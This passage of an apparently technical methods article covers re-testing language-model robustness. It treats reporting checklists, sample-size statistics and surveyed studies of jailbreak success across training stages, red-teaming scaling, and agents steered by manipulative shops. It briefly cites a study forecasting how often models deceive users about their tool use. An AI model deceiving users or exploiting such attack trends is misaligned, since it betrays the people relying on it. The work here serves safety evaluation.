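A later reader needs at least eight pieces of information about a test. The table compares them with two reporting checklists. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for studies of what language models can do. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for medical research with 19 main items and 50 subitems.

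| What to record | VERSIO-AI, version 1.2 | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot | Yes, the exact identifier (item 1) | Name and version (6a) |
| Dates of the test | Yes (3) | For closed models (7c) |
| Reasoning setting | Mode and effort (7 and 8) | Only as part of the general settings (6c) |
| System prompt | Only as part of the prompting strategy (11) | Only as part of the prompting details (6c and 9a) |
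| Tools | Yes (9) | No separate item |
| Sampling settings and number of runs | Yes (12) | Settings such as temperature and seed (6c), but not the number of runs |
| Grader | No separate item | Human assessors (7d) and any models used for labelling (8c) |
| Raw outputs | No separate item | A description of the output (6d) and the availability of the study data (14e) |

Neither checklist is enough for a robustness test. A paper could follow VERSIO-AI without identifying its grader, or follow TRIPOD-LLM without mentioning web search or other tools. Neither checklist explicitly requires authors to publish the raw answers.

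Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper unless it states the model version, the reasoning mode, and whether it is about the best available model or a cheaper one. Their separate specification for VERSIO-AI instead makes the version and the test date essential, and they haven't yet reconciled the two lists. The date is especially useful for a withdrawn model because, if a paper gives only an undated model name, the date may be the only way to work out which snapshot it tested.

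Few papers come close to these standards. Of 3,052 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could check in full, 36 reported every configuration detail that applied to them. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a systematic review of medical trials, found that 23.0% of articles reported a version. Some of those may have given only a name such as "GPT-4", which covers several snapshots. REFINE, another checklist for medical studies, includes the model's name, developer and version in its first item.

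The record can be short. For a hypothetical typo test, it might read: "claude-opus-4-5-20251101 through the Claude API, 1 to 4 December 2026; reasoning off; no system prompt or tools; default temperature; limit of 4,096 tokens; two runs per question; answers graded by matching the option letter." The paper would also need to state the API version and link to the questions, the grading code and all the answers.

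## Judging whether an older result applies to a current model

Suppose a customer support team has read a 2024 paper in which typos lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. In December 2026, the team has to decide whether to put a spelling corrector in front of its current model, which is newer than the paper. Six questions can help the team judge how much to rely on the old result and how large a new test should be.

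### Six questions about an old result

The team should first identify which of the five kinds of claim described earlier its decision depends on. It needs only the direction of the effect to decide whether to install a corrector, but it needs the size of the effect to work out how many staff must fix wrong answers. It needs a ranking to choose between two suppliers, and a ranking from 2024 is of little use because most of the models in it are no longer on sale.

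It should then count how many unrelated models showed the effect. If n unrelated models all lost accuracy, the share p of similar models that would not lose any could still be as high as the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

at 95% confidence. That is 63% for three models, 31% for eight and 14% for twenty. "Similar" here means models from the same period, so the true uncertainty about a 2026 model is larger.

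Knowing the cause of a failure helps if the team can check whether that cause is still present. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, had AI agents shop on simulated websites that steer buyers towards certain products, such as through sponsored listings. Agents often bought the wrong product because they stopped looking after the first few results. This weakness was easy to miss in a small shop, where GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the right product 90% of the time even with the steering. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, it failed in all 50 attempts and never went past the first page. With the steering switched off, it succeeded in that larger shop 90% of the time.

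A nearly solved task gives some reason to expect a smaller effect, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue, but they tested only mild changes to the prompt. Other disturbances can still lower high scores substantially. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), two models that scored 89% to 91% on telecoms tasks lost 20 to 21 points when the testers injected faults. The team should therefore check the current model's accuracy on misspelled questions. If it scores 98% on them, typos can be lowering its accuracy by at most 2 points.

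The fifth question is whether safety training or reasoning has changed, as it almost always has between a 2024 paper and a 2026 model. It is hard to guess whether such changes make a model easier or harder to attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked one model at four successive stages of training. One automated attack succeeded on every request before the model had any training as an assistant, on 42% after the first stage of that training, on 75% after the second and on 79% after the third. Extra safety training on a small Qwen model lowered the same attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but raised another attack's from 36% to 67%.

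Comparisons of released models are just as mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine models and their successors on the same 40 scenarios. Five successors broke the rules less often and four broke them more often, most clearly Grok (up 22.8 points) and GPT (up 14.9 points). In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which covered 72 models, newer GPT models were consistently safer. Whether a line of models is improving can therefore depend on the test. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that resistance to attack rose markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and that Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain.

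Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. In the small shop, GPT-5.5 bought the right product 11.7% of the time at low effort and 50.0% at medium effort. The team should test its model at the effort setting it uses.

The last question is how much it would cost to be wrong about whether the older result applies. Suppose the team handles 100,000 messages a month, a fifth of them contain typos, and each wrong reply costs $2 to correct. A 5-point drop in accuracy on the messages with typos would mean 1,000 extra wrong replies, or $2,000 a month. A test with a few hundred requests would probably cost much less, so there is little reason to rely on the old paper alone.

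### Forecasting robustness from capability

Testing would be less necessary if a model's general capability showed how robust it was. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated these scores with results on safety benchmarks, including several that measure robustness.

| Robustness benchmark | Correlation with capability |
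|---|---|
| ANLI, questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE, with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++, with stronger changes to words | 0.46 |
| Resistance to three sets of jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |

More capable models did better on altered text but, if anything, worse against jailbreaks. The negative correlations are weak enough that chance could explain some of them.

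These benchmarks measure accuracy on the altered questions, not how much accuracy a model loses when questions are altered, so the positive correlations don't show that more capable models lose less. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the ordinary questions behind AdvGLUE had almost the same correlation with capability, 0.62.

*SAGE* (2026) found that the loss in accuracy grew with model size. On altered versions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the smallest Llama model lost 21.8 points and the largest lost 35.9. But the open models all scored between 32% and 38% on the altered questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Much of the pattern could therefore be a floor effect, with the larger models losing more because they started from higher scores.

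FAR.AI first studied how a model's size affects its resistance to attacks. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) found that larger models tended to be harder to attack, but the effect was weak. Random differences in training could outweigh a twofold difference in size, and sometimes a tenfold one.

The fuller study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), used models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly trained to sort text into two categories. On film reviews, an attack that nearly always worked on the smallest model worked less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack.

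Clearer trends appeared after adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, although each example took more computing power. But training against text added to the end of a prompt did not reliably protect any model when the attacker put the text at the beginning. Howe and colleagues also found that attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

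Later work on other kinds of model also gives little support for predicting robustness from size alone. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports attacks on three models that score answer quality, and the middle-sized one was generally the hardest to fool.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, made a more precise forecast. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings and related success to the difference in capability. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, written as fractions, then

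gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

They assumed that a skilled human attacker corresponds to a score of 0.898. The formula then gives a success rate of 64% against a target that scores 80%, 30% against one that scores 90%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. These figures depend on how well a human attacker can be compared to a model that scores 0.898. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, which used human attackers, a target model's capability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack.

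Xu, Han and colleagues' *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured capability and robustness directly in more recent models. It ran ten models as agents on 25 professional tasks and 25 software tasks. The researchers removed information that the agent needed and could ask for, added irrelevant information, or made some of the information wrong. The table shows how much of its original score each of six models lost.

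| Model | Loss on professional tasks | Loss on software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.5% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.4% | 55.6% |

The three most capable of the ten models lost less than half as much performance as the others on average, but with so few models the link between capability and robustness wasn't statistically significant. The two DeepSeek models differ by one point on the capability index, yet one lost ten times as much as the other on professional tasks. GLM-5.2 was more robust than its predecessor on one set of tasks and less robust on the other. Some of these figures are uncertain because GLM-5.2 originally scored only 16% on the software tasks, equivalent to four tasks out of 25. Even so, Xu and colleagues have good reason to advise people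 to measure robustness in the setting where they will use the model.

### What a few new measurements add

Forecasts of a new model's scores improve quickly once they include a few of its actual results. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted benchmark scores for 27 models using only models released earlier, plus a few scores from the new one. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. The error with five scores is as large as many of the losses that typos cause, so this method can't replace a robustness test.

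Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used a method closer to a re-test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. From these replies, they predicted how often the new model would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving users about its use of tools. Where a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. An older kind of evaluation, which used prompts that had made previous models misbehave, was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

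But the new method was not clearly more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low, probably because the test environment differed from the real product. Assuming no change is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it is wrong whenever robustness has changed, and readers of an old paper want to know whether it has.

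### Why a trend from older models can break

Scores can look flat across model generations because the test is too hard for every model tested. In the small shop in *CAVEAT*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the right product at low reasoning effort, but GPT-5.5 succeeded 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. Extrapolating from the three older models would have missed this improvement. Those models may have been getting closer to success without the score showing it.

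Trends also break when developers change how they train models. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their capability suggested, perhaps because Meta had put unusual effort into training them to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues left these models out when fitting their curve. Later Llama models fit the general pattern, so a forecast based on the early ones would have overestimated their robustness.

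Even the direction of a result can change. In the 2024 data from Ren and colleagues, more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak, but a year later Panfilov and colleagues found them harder to jailbreak. The two studies used different attacks as well as different models, so the models alone may not explain the reversal. Panfilov and colleagues also show that stronger attacks shift their curve, so a forecast can fail because attackers have improved, even if the model stays the same.

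An estimated trend also depends on the starting date of the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) predicted about 4.5 units of capability three years ahead using data from 2023 onwards, but about 3.8 when it included older models. Robustness studies usually cover far fewer models, so one or two old ones can change the slope even more.

### A quick re-test

The support team can settle most of this with a small test. It takes questions from its own work, adds typos in the way the 2024 paper did, and runs both versions on its current model. Let b be the share of questions that typos turn from right to wrong, c the share they turn from wrong to right, and d = b − c the drop in accuracy. The number of questions needed is

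n = (1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the drop is as large as assumed. If the old paper reports that 14% of answers became wrong and 4% became right, then

n = (1.96 × √0.18 + 0.84 × √0.17)² / 0.10², or about 139

If the paper gives only the 10-point drop, the team has to estimate b and c from a small pilot. If 20% of the questions were newly wrong and 10% newly right, the drop would be the same, but the test would need about 233 questions.

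Suppose the team runs 139 questions, and typos turn 5 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right. The drop and its standard error are

(5 − 3) / 139 = 1.4 points

√(5 + 3 − (5 − 3)²/139) / 139 = 2.0 points

The 95% interval is 1.4 ± 1.96 × 2.0, or about −2.5 to 5.4 points. The formula is rough because only eight answers changed. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count for each of the four possible outcomes (right both times, wrong both times, newly wrong and newly right) and gives an interval of −2.7 to 5.6 points.

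This result rules out a 10-point drop on questions like these, but not a 5-point drop. If typos changed 7% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a test with 139 questions would detect the resulting 5-point drop only about half the time. If the true drop is 1.4 points, the team would need about 355 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point drop.

We also can't tell from this result exactly how much better the new model is than the old ones, because the old figure has its own margin of error. If the 2024 study used 200 questions, the interval around its drop was about 4 to 16 points. Even if both tests used the same method, the difference between the two drops is then 8.6 points, with an interval of about 1.6 to 15.5.

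The test takes 278 requests. A second run of the correctly spelled questions would take another 139 and show how many answers change without typos.

### Four verdicts

The table is for a team that decided before the test that a drop must be at least 2 points to matter and that a drop of 5 to 15 points counts as similar to the old result.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Example of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
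| Still applies | The whole interval lies within the range set around the old drop | 6 to 14 points |
| Applies in direction only | The interval excludes zero but extends outside that range | 1.3 to 6.7 points |
| No longer applies | The whole interval lies below the smallest drop that matters | −0.3 to 1.3 points |
| Unknown | Any other result, or no re-test | −2.5 to 5.4 points |

A very small but statistically significant drop meets the conditions for both "applies in direction only" and "no longer applies". For a practical decision, the team can treat the older result as no longer applying.

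The amount of data needed depends on the verdict. With 400 questions, 14% newly wrong and 4% newly right would give the example interval for "still applies", while 6% newly wrong and 2% newly right would give the one for "applies in direction only". The example interval for "no longer applies" takes about 2,000 questions, with 2% newly wrong and 1.5% newly right. The team's result, from 139 questions, counts as unknown because it can't rule out a drop of 2 points. If only a drop of 6 points or more mattered, the same questions would be enough to conclude that the finding no longer applies.

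Without a re-test, an old paper can support at most a provisional conclusion about the direction of an effect, and only if the effect appeared in many unrelated models, including recent ones. Ideally, the cause of the effect is also still present. The evidence on typos from Romanou and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions. A newer release date or a higher benchmark score isn't enough to conclude that a finding no longer applies.

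For low-stakes uses, it is often fine to act on an older result without knowing whether it applies to the current model. For example, a team that sorts newsletter replies can install a free spelling corrector, read a few dozen results each month and fix any mistakes. If the older result turns out not to apply, the team has wasted very little effort.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If nobody knows whether an older result applies to the current model, that uncertainty has to count against the system until someone tests it. The lack of a re-test doesn't suggest that a weakness found in a 2024 paper has gone, or that the current model resists an attack that earlier models resisted.

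A re-test for a safety case also has to be much larger. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who tries a few hundred times at that rate will probably succeed. A re-test of attacks also has to include a search for new ones, since old attacks developed on weak models rarely work on robust models.

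Rare accidents are even harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. A safety case that depends on such failures being rare therefore needs other support, such as tests aimed at the most dangerous situations and safeguards that work even when the model fails.
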